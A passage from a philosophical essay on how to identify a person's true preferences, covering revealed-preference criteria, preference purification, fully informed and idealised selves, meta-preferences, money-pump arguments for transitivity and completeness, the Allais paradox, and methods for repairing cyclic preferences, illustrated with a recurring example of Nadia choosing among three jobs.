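Nadia never takes the sandwich when she could have cake or fruit, so both are better for her than the sandwich. But she sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so the criterion doesn't rank those two. This doesn't mean they are equally good. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because a single contrary choice removes a ranking and no later choice can restore it.

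The remaining rankings can't be circular. If cake were better than fruit, fruit better than the sandwich, and the sandwich better than cake, Nadia couldn't choose any of them from a counter with all three, because a better one would always be available.

The gaps can be large. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, which Infante and colleagues discuss, some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would need to sell it. Others chose between a mug and various amounts of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. If one person gave both answers, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but it would not rank the mug against $5.

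Bernheim and Rangel suggested narrowing such gaps by ignoring "suspect" choices. A choice is suspect if something impaired the person's ability to notice information, process it or carry out her decision. If Nadia took cake only because she was on the phone and didn't see the fruit, we can ignore that choice, and her remaining choices rank fruit above cake. If she saw both foods every time, we have no reason to ignore any of her choices.

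In other cases it is harder to tell which choices are suspect. *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián 2019) examines two proposals. John Beshears and colleagues distrust choices that are passive, complex, spread over time, based on little personal experience or influenced by marketing. Hunt Allcott and Cass Sunstein recommend relying on choices that are informed, considered and active and, when people tend to give too much weight to the present, on long-term choices.

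Špecián objects that few choices would pass if we applied such tests strictly. Nadia's decision to sign with the bank was active, but it was complex, affected her for years, drew on little experience of changing jobs and came after a pile of brochures. It fails four of the five tests in the first list, even though it was one of the most important choices she has made. Špecián adds that expertise can change what someone likes. The same wine tastes different to an expert than to a beginner, so the expert's choices may be a poor guide to what the beginner would enjoy.

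### Purification and the inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned without error. Hausman calls this preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein rely on it in their book *Nudge* (2008), where they propose steering people towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves". They have in mind the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

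In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a numerical method for doctors and other professionals who must decide on a client's behalf. The professionals use the client's earlier answers to estimate how she distorts probabilities and how much more weight she gives to losses than to gains. Then they remove both effects and maximise her expected utility.

We can apply part of this method to the lottery question that gave the bank a utility of 0.6. Suppose Nadia's other answers suggest that she treats a 0.6 chance of the hospital as though it were 0.5. The method then lowers the bank's utility to 0.5. An adviser choosing for her between the bank and a 0.55 chance of the hospital would pick the lottery, although Nadia would turn it down. This corrects a mistake if she misjudged the odds. But if she understood them and was willing to give something up for certainty,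 the adviser has replaced her attitude to risk with one that economists find more rational.

The mug valuations present the same difficulty. Sellers valued the mug at $7.12, about 2.3 times the choosers' $3.12. An economist who regards the sellers' loss aversion as a bias could divide their figure by that ratio to get $3.12. Infante and colleagues reply that the inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

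Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, which the person's psychology distorts. To test this idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he still has to weigh health against pleasure, and they know of no argument that reasoning must always yield an answer. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner breaks no principle of reasoning by taking the food that attracts him because it is at the front.

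SuperReasoner could make up a ranking to satisfy a demand that rational people rank every pair of options, but this would not reveal a preference that Joe had all along.

Hausman answered that purification doesn't require an inner agent. In his example, a woman cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but occasionally has one and regrets it straight afterwards. We can conclude from her other attitudes that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise, but they still think his example makes sense only if we assume an inner rational agent.

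On a more developed defence, purified preferences are those a person would have if her attitudes fitted together properly. For example, her preferences would not run in a circle, and she would intend to do whatever she believed her goals required. This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, because it describes a relation among her attitudes and doesn't require any part of her mind to have produced the purified preferences already. However, there is usually more than one way to make a person's attitudes fit. Joe could become consistent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit.

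Purification therefore seems justified when a person's other attitudes clearly favour one side, as the woman's do, but not when they leave the matter open, as Joe's do. Even regret is imperfect evidence, since people may express it because others expect them to. *you are not too irrational to know your preferences* warns against using "rationality" to shame people out of what they want. If the woman had considered the health risks and decided the pleasure was worth them, she would have a good answer to anyone who called her binges irrational.

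### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, in terms of what she would want with full information. This is the idealised preference introduced at the start. These philosophers differ in how they imagine improving the person and what they would then ask her.

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant available information at the appropriate times. Nobody may use praise, blame or rewards to influence her. Someone who dislikes all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his dislike if he repeatedly reflected on how few dogs bite. But thinking vividly about facts can also remove desires that seem sensible. As Allan Gibbard pointed out, someone who dwelt on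 what was happening inside his companions' digestive systems might no longer want to eat with them.

Railton asks what an informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. This matters because an informed person's own desires may be a bad guide for someone less informed. A fully informed Lonnie would not want to see a doctor to find out what was wrong, but he might well want the actual Lonnie to see one.

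Michael Smith similarly holds that what we have reason to do depends on what our fully rational selves would advise. In an example he adapted from Gary Watson, a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he goes over in his actual state, he will probably lose control, so his rational self would advise him to leave. Smith also claims that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in given circumstances, which Railton's account doesn't depend on.

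The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity in 2004. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. He proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is inside, but the diamond is in box B, so helping Fred means giving him box B.

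Yudkowsky recognised that most cases would be harder than Fred's. Predictions of what someone would want might be very uncertain, which he called "spread". Her extrapolated wishes might contradict each other ("muddle") or be so far from her present wishes that she couldn't easily understand them ("distance"). Fred's case has almost none of these problems, and he would accept the correction as soon as he looked in the boxes.

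### Comparing whole lives

Full information is a hard requirement to meet. In 1994 David Sobel objected that some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, and that nobody could have all this experience at once. For example, to learn what life is like for an Amish farmer who has never known any other, an ideal adviser must not know what it is like to live in New York. But to compare the two lives, the adviser must know what both are like.

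The adviser could try living each life in turn, losing her memory after each one and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted this would work, because remembering a life is different from living it, and her reaction to the memories may depend on which came last or on what sort of person she is by then.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how people appreciate a life depends partly on their own character. A cautious person and an adventurous one may know the same facts about a year at sea but experience it very differently. Nobody can be both at once, and an adviser who was neither might not understand either experience. Rosati also asked why an actual person should care what this adviser wanted for her. If Nadia would have to become almost unrecognisable to be fully informed, the resulting preferences might seem no more hers than a stranger's.

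One reply is that people rarely need to compare every possible life. If Nadia is choosing between the bank and the university, she can spend a week at each and talk to people who have moved from one to the other. She will still lack some information, but she will know more than before, and she can judge whether the experience is changing her in ways she would rather avoid. Experiences that change a person's preferences raise further problems. The reply is good for practical purposes, but accepting it means giving up the idea that full information defines what is good for her.

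In another reply, Rosati suggested in 1996 that the improved conditions should count only if the person, thinking clearly under ordinary conditions, would accept that what she would want under the improved ones matters. That gives her a reason to listen to the adviser, but her present attitudes then help determine what counts as an improvement.

### Choosing the ideal conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has found the view that value is whatever one's idealised self would want attractive, but he doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that run computations the actual Carlsmith can't understand. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but his idealised self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. On this view, he can't check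 that claim against an independent truth about value. He has to know whether the procedure that produced this being improved his values or merely replaced them.

Carlsmith's charge of circularity concerns who chooses the procedure for correcting his preferences. If his present self chooses it, the choice may reflect the very ignorance and bias that the procedure is supposed to remove. If his idealised self chooses it, we need to know which procedure produced that self. The idealised self's approval doesn't show that the procedure is sound, because successful brainwashing could also produce someone who approves of it. Requiring only full information might avoid the circularity, but information alone doesn't tell us how to resolve a conflict between two things someone values for their own sake.

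His second objection is indeterminacy. Suppose a novel contains no false statements, but altruists who read it usually become selfish. An altruist could see this change as insight or as brainwashing, and after reading the novel she would probably call it insight. The preferences she ends up with may also depend on the order in which she reads books, meets people and has experiences. Reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgements and principles, allows the same variation, because people can balance the two in different ways.

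A defender can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar results. Even if the results differ, they may still agree about a great deal. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so doing that would still be a mistake for him.

Nadia could try this on a small scale by reconsidering the three jobs on five weekends, each time starting with a different job or talking to a different friend. If she ranks the hospital first all five times, the order of her thoughts probably isn't the reason. If she ranks the bank above the university three times and below it twice, she has little reason to treat the majority ranking as her true preference.

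Deferring to such procedures is a safer bet for someone with few convictions than for someone with firm ones. The argument for deferring is that if the procedures converge, there is something to learn, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another. But a person with firm convictions can lose something she cares about by following a procedure that leads somewhere arbitrary.

Carlsmith's final objection is that Nadia would be too passive if she treated her idealised self's preferences as the truth about what to value. She would always be trying to discover what someone else has decided. Her idealised self would also have to decide what to value, because full information wouldn't settle the question, so at some point someone has to choose without an answer to copy. Carlsmith suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom we can follow or ignore.

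This seems right about choices like Nadia's, where she may have no settled preference to find. But we can still correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes. Lonnie can decide how much he cares about comfort and health, but whether milk cures his dehydration doesn't depend on what he believes.

### Wanting not to want a cigarette

Suppose Nadia's brother smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has all the relevant information. Whenever he lights one, he prefers smoking it to going without, but he wishes he didn't have that preference. This wish is a meta-preference. It doesn't contradict his preference for the cigarette, because the wish is about what he wants rather than about smoking.

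One approach is to side with the wish the person endorses. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this approach in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), a response to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that much talk about self-control problems reflects what people think they should say. On Caplan's view, a drinker may say he wants to stop because people have more sympathy for those who regret their drinking than for those who admit they prefer it to their families.

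Alexander answered that people also struggle with temptation when nobody is watching. He described a "naive" theory, on which the drinker really wants to stop but his unconscious mind takes over his actions, and a "cynical" theory, on which he really wants to drink but his conscious mind misleads him about it. Alexander thought both theories described the same events and differed only in which preference counted as real. He sided with the conscious mind because it was capable of reason, morality and experience. He also mentioned his own obsessive-compulsive disorder, which could leave him uncomfortable unless he closed a door 82 times. It is hard to see why he should have taken that urge into account when deciding how to spend his day.

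The economist Robin Hanson replied that he favoured a compromise between the conflicting parts of a person. Critics also objected that Alexander's evidence for trusting the conscious mind came from the conscious mind itself. Alexander replied that this was true of all his beliefs, so the objection would prevent him from judging anything. That is a fair reply to a general objection, but it doesn't show that the side a person endorses is right in a particular case.

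Hanson had also argued more generally that both sides can expect to do better from compromise than from all-out conflict. Nadia's brother might get little pleasure from 20 cigarettes if he feels guilty about each one. A limit of eight, smoked without guilt, could leave both sides of him better off. But Caplan, discussing Hanson's general argument on Econlib (2009), asked whether some parties might have an advantage in conflict, and pointed out that it takes only one willing side to start a fight. The brother will still crave a ninth cigarette after agreeing to the limit that morning.

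Alexander later made a similar objection, comparing negotiation with the unconscious to negotiation with a tornado. He argued that an urge to eat a cookie isn't a real preference for eating cookies. Someone on a diet might gladly press a button to remove the urge, but would have no urge to press one that sent a distant cookie straight to his stomach. A child who wants to be an astronaut, however, would refuse to have that ambition removed. These tests are useful, but they don't always separate urges from preferences. People who crave heroin can be inventive about getting it, and one reader told Alexander that he avoided anti-procrastination techniques because he feared they would work.

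In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Wei Dai used an imaginary agent with two sides to show why it matters which one we choose. The unconscious side, the "master", wants health, sex, status and power. The conscious side, the "slave", controls the agent's actions and seeks pleasure, but the master can give it new goals without the slave knowing. The slave may sincerely love mathematics for years, then suddenly prefer politics because the master has found a better route to status.

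Dai considered three ways to extract this agent's preferences. If we treat the agent as a whole, its love of mathematics may turn out to be only a means to status. If we count only the conscious part, the answer depends on when we ask. We could also look for a compromise between the two parts, but Dai said he didn't understand the rationale for one. Another problem is that the result of bargaining depends on each side's power. If Nadia's brother were more addicted, he might get more cigarettes even though smoking was no more important to him.

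Meta-preferences are useful here because they come from the person himself, but they aren't always right. A gay teenager whose parents taught him that his desires were sinful may sincerely wish to be rid of them. If we automatically sided with his meta-preference, we would be helping to enforce his parents' prejudice. Carlsmith points out that a desire about desires is still a desire, and we need a further reason to let it overrule the others.

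We can therefore test a meta-preference as we would any other preference. Nadia's brother could ask himself whether he would still want to quit if nobody knew he smoked, whether the wish depends on any false beliefs, and whether he has it on good days as well as bad ones. The teenager's wish might disappear if he learned that his parents were wrong, while the brother's would probably survive accurate information about smoking. If it did, that would be a strong reason to help him quit. He should also find out what he gets from smoking. If it is mainly an excuse to leave his desk every hour, he could quit and still take the breaks.

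## Testing preferences for consistency

A person's preferences can be inconsistent even after she has corrected the false beliefs behind each of them. Suppose Nadia has visited the hospital, the bank and the university, and compares the jobs there on interest, pay and commute. She prefers one job to another if it is better on at least two of these criteria.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
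| Interest | Hospital | Bank | University |
| Pay | Bank | University | Hospital |
| Commute | University | Hospital | Bank |

The hospital job is more interesting than the bank job and has a better commute. The bank job is more interesting than the university job and pays better. The university job pays better than the hospital job and has a better commute. Preferring the first job in each comparison looks sensible, but together the three preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) traces a similar example to Kenneth May, who published it in 1954.

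Transitivity, one of the four axioms behind expected utility, forbids cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists look for cycles in purchase records, but an interviewer can also find them in a few answers. The interviewer then has to decide whether the conflict is a fault and, if so, which answer should change.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a fault is that someone could exploit them. Suppose Nadia holds an offer from the hospital, and a recruiter can exchange it for one from the university or the bank at $1 a swap. She prefers the university to the hospital, so she pays $1 to swap. She prefers the bank to the university, so she pays another $1. She prefers the hospital to the bank, so she pays a third. She now has the offer she started with and is $3 poorer, and the recruiter can repeat the process.

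The argument assumes that Nadia would pay something for each swap. Gustafsson defends this by saying that anyone who prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, so they would still prefer it at a small enough price. If Nadia cared only about whole dollars and a dollar was too much, the recruiter could ask her to accept a small chance of losing one. The price can be anything she cares about losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she must remain willing to pay no matter how much she has already paid, which is more plausible for the third dollar than for the thirty-thousandth.

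The argument also assumes that Nadia treats each swap as the last. Suppose instead that she knows the recruiter will propose at most three swaps and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she held the bank's offer, she would pay to get the hospital's back. Swapping to the bank would therefore leave her with the hospital and $3 poorer, while stopping at the university would leave her with the university and $1 poorer. She prefers the university to the hospital, so she swaps once and stops. She has paid $1 for a job she prefers, and nobody has exploited her.

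The recruiter could respond by repeating any offer Nadia refuses, up to three offers in all. This makes the money pump work again only if she trusts herself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires such trust, and prefers a pump in which the payment comes first.

In this version, the recruiter asks Nadia for $1 to let her keep the hospital's offer. If she refuses, he will offer her the bank in exchange for the hospital. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the university in exchange for the hospital. He leaves as soon as she accepts anything. Nadia reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the university because she prefers it to the hospital. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the bank and the university, and she would take the bank. At the start, she is choosing between the hospital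 with $1 less and the bank. She prefers the hospital even with $1 less, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the hospital without paying. With more rounds of the same kind, Gustafsson raises the loss to over $1,000,000.

Nadia could still escape by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to it. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that an agent who can see the whole sequence of offers doesn't need to decide on them one by one. Gustafsson rejects this kind of resolve. He holds that whether a choice is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still get, a principle he calls decision-tree separability.

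Even without that principle, the pump shows that Nadia's plan to save her dollar requires her to act against one of her three preferences. At the last offer, she must turn down the university, although she prefers it to the hospital and could have it. The cycle also causes trouble without a recruiter. If all three employers make her an offer on the same day, then whichever job she takes, she prefers another one that she could have had.

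### Gaps between options

Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, needs a separate argument. Suppose Nadia cannot rank the bank against the university, and a $500 cut in the bank's salary would not change this. But she prefers the bank at full salary to the bank at $500 less.

She starts with the bank's offer. The recruiter suggests the university instead, and she agrees because she doesn't prefer the bank. He then suggests the bank again at $500 less, and she agrees because she doesn't prefer the university to that offer either. She never takes an option she likes less than the one she gives up, but she ends up with a worse version of the offer she started with.

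Unlike a cycle, a gap in her preferences doesn't give her a reason to make these swaps. She might equally well have stopped at the university, and then the recruiter would have gained nothing. She can also protect herself by never taking an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. After giving up the bank at full pay, she would refuse the bank at $500 less and keep the university.

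Gustafsson objects that this rule lets a sunk cost guide her. By the time of the second swap, the bank's original offer is gone, and he thinks only the remaining options should matter. In his view, her mistake was making the first swap, which exposed her to a loss and could not lead to anything she preferred to what she had. So a rational agent with preferential gaps would refuse it as a precaution.

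He then shows that a recruiter can exploit the precautions. Suppose Nadia holds the bank's offer at full pay and knows that the recruiter will propose these replacements for it in turn, leaving when she accepts one:

1. the bank at $500 less
2. the bank at $1,000 less
3. the university at full pay
4. the university at $500 less

If none of these pay cuts is large enough to make Nadia prefer one employer to the other, she might either accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the university at $500 less, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the university at full pay, so out of caution she would accept it. This means that at the second offer she is really choosing between the bank at $1,000 less and the university, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first could therefore leave her with the bank at $1,000 less, and couldn't get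 her anything she prefers to the bank at $500 less. So she accepts the first offer and loses $500, although she would have lost nothing by refusing all four.

The rule about past options also protects Nadia from this scheme. If she has refused the bank at $500 less, she would not take it at $1,000 less, and if she has refused the university at full pay, she would not take it at $500 less. She can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that she will end up with either the bank or the university at full pay. The dispute is about whether she may take past options into account.

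The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks she may. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that the famous theorems about expected utility don't show that an agent who breaks the axioms will lose out. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about losses. "Dutch book" theorems are about guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. An argument for completeness therefore needs further premises, such as decision-tree separability, and Thornley rejects them in favour of a rule like Nadia's.

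Sami Petersen reaches a similar conclusion more formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He distinguishes an agent whose preferences never force it into a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. For the stronger property, he proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent chooses among whole plans instead of judging each swap alone. He builds on work by Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rational preferences may have gaps as long as they contain no cycle in which at least one step is a strict preference.

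Thornley and Petersen seem to have the stronger argument. Sunk costs are a bad guide when they lead someone to take the option she likes less. Nadia has no preference between the university and the bank at $500 less, so considering what she gave up doesn't lead her to do that. It would if her preferences formed a cycle. Suppose she had swapped the hospital for the university. Because she had turned down the hospital, the same rule would forbid her to move on to the bank, even though she prefers it to the university.

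The rule makes Nadia's preferences harder to learn. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's agent merely gives up its gaps at the start instead of later. Once Nadia has turned down the bank at full pay, she will refuse the bank at $500 less every time, just as she would if she preferred the university. An observer who sees only the refusal will wrongly conclude that she does.

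A careless questionnaire can make incomplete preferences look inconsistent. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If the interviewer records both missing preferences as ties, the answers will contradict each other, because two ties with anchovy imply a tie between pepperoni and mushroom.

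### The Allais choices

Independence, the axiom that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries leaves their order alone, has the most famous counterexample. The economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. Imagine drawing one of 100 tickets, with these prizes:

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
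| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, because both will probably pay nothing and Gamble 4 has a much bigger prize. But the two gambles in each pair pay the same as each other on 89 of the tickets. On the other 11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. If the tickets that pay the same within each pair don't matter, anyone who chooses Gamble 1 should also choose Gamble 3.

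No utility function fits the popular choices. Give $0 a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of *x*. Choosing Gamble 1 requires *x* > 0.1 + 0.89*x*, so 0.11*x* > 0.1. Choosing Gamble 4 requires the opposite, 0.11*x* < 0.1.

Gustafsson builds a pump for this case too. The simplest version also assumes that Nadia would take a certain $1 million over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, a preference that the Allais choices don't imply but that often goes with them. Suppose she holds Gamble 4. The recruiter will first reveal whether her ticket is among the 89. If it isn't, he will offer her $1 million in place of her 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and she knows she would accept. If she lets him make the offer, she effectively holds Gamble 3, which she likes less than Gamble 4. So she pays him $1 at the start not to make it, though she could have kept Gamble 4 for free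 by refusing the offer when it came. Gustafsson also has a longer pump that relies only on the Allais choices.

As with cycles, the argument works only if Nadia ignores her earlier plans. She could also deny that her choices conflict, because winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to pay nothing. If so, the zeros in the table stand for different outcomes, and the shared tickets no longer make the two pairs equivalent. Whether this defence is fair depends on which differences should count as making two outcomes distinct.

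Leonard Savage at first made the popular choices, even though a version of independence was central to his theory. After setting out the prizes by ticket, he switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Researchers have since tested whether other people also come to see their original choices as errors.

### Do people want to follow the axioms?

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to test whether they would break the axioms, discussed any violations with them in person, and let them change their answers. People may give in during such a conversation because an expert has embarrassed them. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky instead gave people written arguments for and against their choices in Allais's problem and a similar one by Daniel Ellsberg, and few changed their minds.

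Both studies discussed the axioms only in connection with particular decisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people whether they wanted to follow an axiom in general. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules that used coloured circles to stand for lotteries. The transitivity rule, for example, would choose A over C for anyone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants could let the rule choose or make the choice themselves, and either decision could affect what they earned. They then made 33 choices among actual lotteries. Finally, they saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

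About 85% of people adopted each axiom. To check that they weren't just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 11% adopted these. But people who wanted to follow an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't adopted it.

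People dealt with the violations as follows, in percentages that may not add up to 100 because of rounding:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice each time | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
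| All reversed rules | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |

(Dominance means choosing a lottery that is at least as likely as the other to beat any given amount.)

When people's choices broke transitivity, they changed the choices about thirteen times as often as they gave up the rule, which is good evidence that they regard cycles as mistakes. Nearly half of the independence violations stayed in place, probably because many people didn't see how a rule about mixtures of lotteries applied to their choices. They left dominance violations in place just as often, even though 90% had adopted dominance, more than any other rule, so leaving a violation in place doesn't necessarily mean that people stood by it. Some people also seem to have grown tired, since the share of conflicts left alone rose from 31% at the first opportunity to revise to 40% at the last.

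An online follow-up with 500 people further weakens the case for independence. When people's choices broke independence, they changed the choices to fit in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the reversed rule, which hardly anyone could want on reflection, the figures were 31% and 22%. These revisions may therefore show little more than that people go along with whatever rule they are shown. People who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. This is a correlation within one study, but it doesn't support the idea that careful thinkers end up agreeing with Savage.

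### Repairing a cycle

An interviewer who finds a cycle should start by asking the same questions again, because careless answers can produce one. Suppose Nadia really ranks the hospital first, the bank second and the university third, but gives the wrong answer to any question 10% of the time. Her three answers will form a cycle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the interviewer asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error on each pair falls to 2.8% and the chance of a cycle to less than 3%. This works only if the errors are independent, so it is better to ask on different days and vary which job comes first. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 46% of those who wanted to make the same choice every time failed to do so at least once.

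If the cycle remains, the interviewer may have misdescribed the options. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. The apparent cycle arises because "staying at home" describes two different options, one cowardly and one not. If we separate them, Maurice has a consistent ranking: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

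But anyone could escape any cycle this way. Nadia could say that choosing the hospital over the bank is a different option from choosing the hospital over the university. Broome therefore distinguishes two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar principle, and notes that a person may reasonably care about cowardice, but not about the mere identity of the rejected option. This is a normative assumption that no further answers from Maurice could establish.

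A further choice can test whether Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home only because staying at home seems cowardly to him. Suppose he has already climbed the mountain once, so that staying at home would no longer seem cowardly. If he would now rather stay at home, it was right to redescribe his options to include the cowardice. If he still prefers mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle after all, and a recruiter could exploit it.

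Donald Davidson went further and compared preference to length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what numbers for length meant, so we must try to interpret it as transitive. He thought the same of "preferred to". This is sensible advice for an interviewer, since an apparent cycle often means she has misunderstood. But she can take it too far with a case like Nadia's, whose cycle comes from counting the attributes on which each job is better. No charitable description of the jobs will remove it.

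The interviewer can then ask Nadia how confident she is that each preference would survive further thought. Suppose she has considered how much each difference matters, as well as which job she prefers, and still reports all three preferences. She is 90% confident that she would still prefer the hospital to the bank, 80% confident about the bank over the university, and only 55% confident about the university over the hospital.

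The obvious repair is to reverse the preference she is least sure of, which gives the ranking hospital, bank, university. To see how strongly her answers favour this, treat the three confidences as independent probabilities. Reversing any one preference breaks the cycle:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| University over hospital | Hospital, bank, university | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.324 |
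| Bank over university | University, hospital, bank | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.099 |
| Hospital over bank | Bank, university, hospital | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.044 |

The first repair is more than three times as probable as the second and seven times as probable as the third. Three other rankings are possible if she reverses two or more preferences, and all six rankings together have a probability of 0.595. The remaining 0.405 is the probability of a cycle. If Nadia assumes that her preferences don't form a cycle, the probability that she ranks the hospital above the university is 0.441 / 0.595, or about 74%. Her slight lean towards the university has become a fairly clear preference for the hospital, because her two more secure answers both count against that lean.

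These figures depend on the three answers being independent, and they may not be. If all three reflect the same doubtful view about commuting, they could all be wrong. Confidence also differs from importance. Nadia could be 90% sure of a preference that hardly matters to her and 55% sure of one that would shape her next ten years, and she would do well to spend more time on the second before reversing it.

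She may also find that 55% doesn't express a lean at all, and that she can't compare the university with the hospital. But she can't consistently leave those two jobs unranked and keep her other preferences. If she prefers the hospital to the bank and the bank to the university, transitivity requires her to prefer the hospital to the university. Without that preference, she might give up the hospital for the university, pay $1 to move to the bank, and pay another $1 to get back to the hospital.

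To leave a gap in her ranking, she has to withdraw a second preference. She gives up the least by keeping the hospital above the bank, which she is 90% sure of, and leaving the university unranked against both. This means withdrawing a preference she was 80% sure of, so it makes sense only if her difficulty in comparing the university with the hospital gives her reason to doubt how she compares it with the bank. It may be the right choice if she knows little about university work, or if the university isn't hiring this year and she doesn't need to decide.

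### Whether to become consistent

Nadia could make her ranking transitive by reversing any one of her three preferences, or by judging all three jobs equally good. Transitivity gives no reason to choose one of these repairs over another. Her confidence favoured one of them, but the interviewer had to ask about that separately. The Allais choices raise the same problem. Independence rules out choosing both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, but it doesn't determine which choice was the mistake. Savage kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Someone else could satisfy independence equally well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

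Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason to become coherent. People usually answer that it will otherwise lose money for nothing, but the agent itself thinks it paid for a series of improvements. Nadia ends up with the hospital's offer and $3 less, which is worse than where she began, yet she thought each of the three steps was worth the price. It isn't clear why she should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

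Grace suggests that a small inconsistency may spread. Suppose someone values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. For that person, $1 is as good as an apple and an apple is as good as $2, so $1 is as good as $2. If they value a loaf of bread at $2, it is worth both one apple and two. Continuing in this way, they can justify almost any valuation, including that it would be good to become more coherent and that it would be good to become less so. Grace notes that real people don't seem to be indifferent between everything and seem to grow more coherent over time, and she asks why.

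Part of the answer is that people don't hold all the preferences that their other preferences imply. If asked directly whether she would rather have the hospital's offer or the same offer with $3 less, Nadia will choose the first without hesitation. She is far more certain of that than of her 55% preference for the university over the hospital. So she has a reason to give up the weaker preference, and it comes from something else she wants. This does not amount to a general duty to be coherent, because an agent that held every preference in the cycle as firmly as its preference for keeping its money would have no such reason, even if someone pointed out the loss.

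## Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

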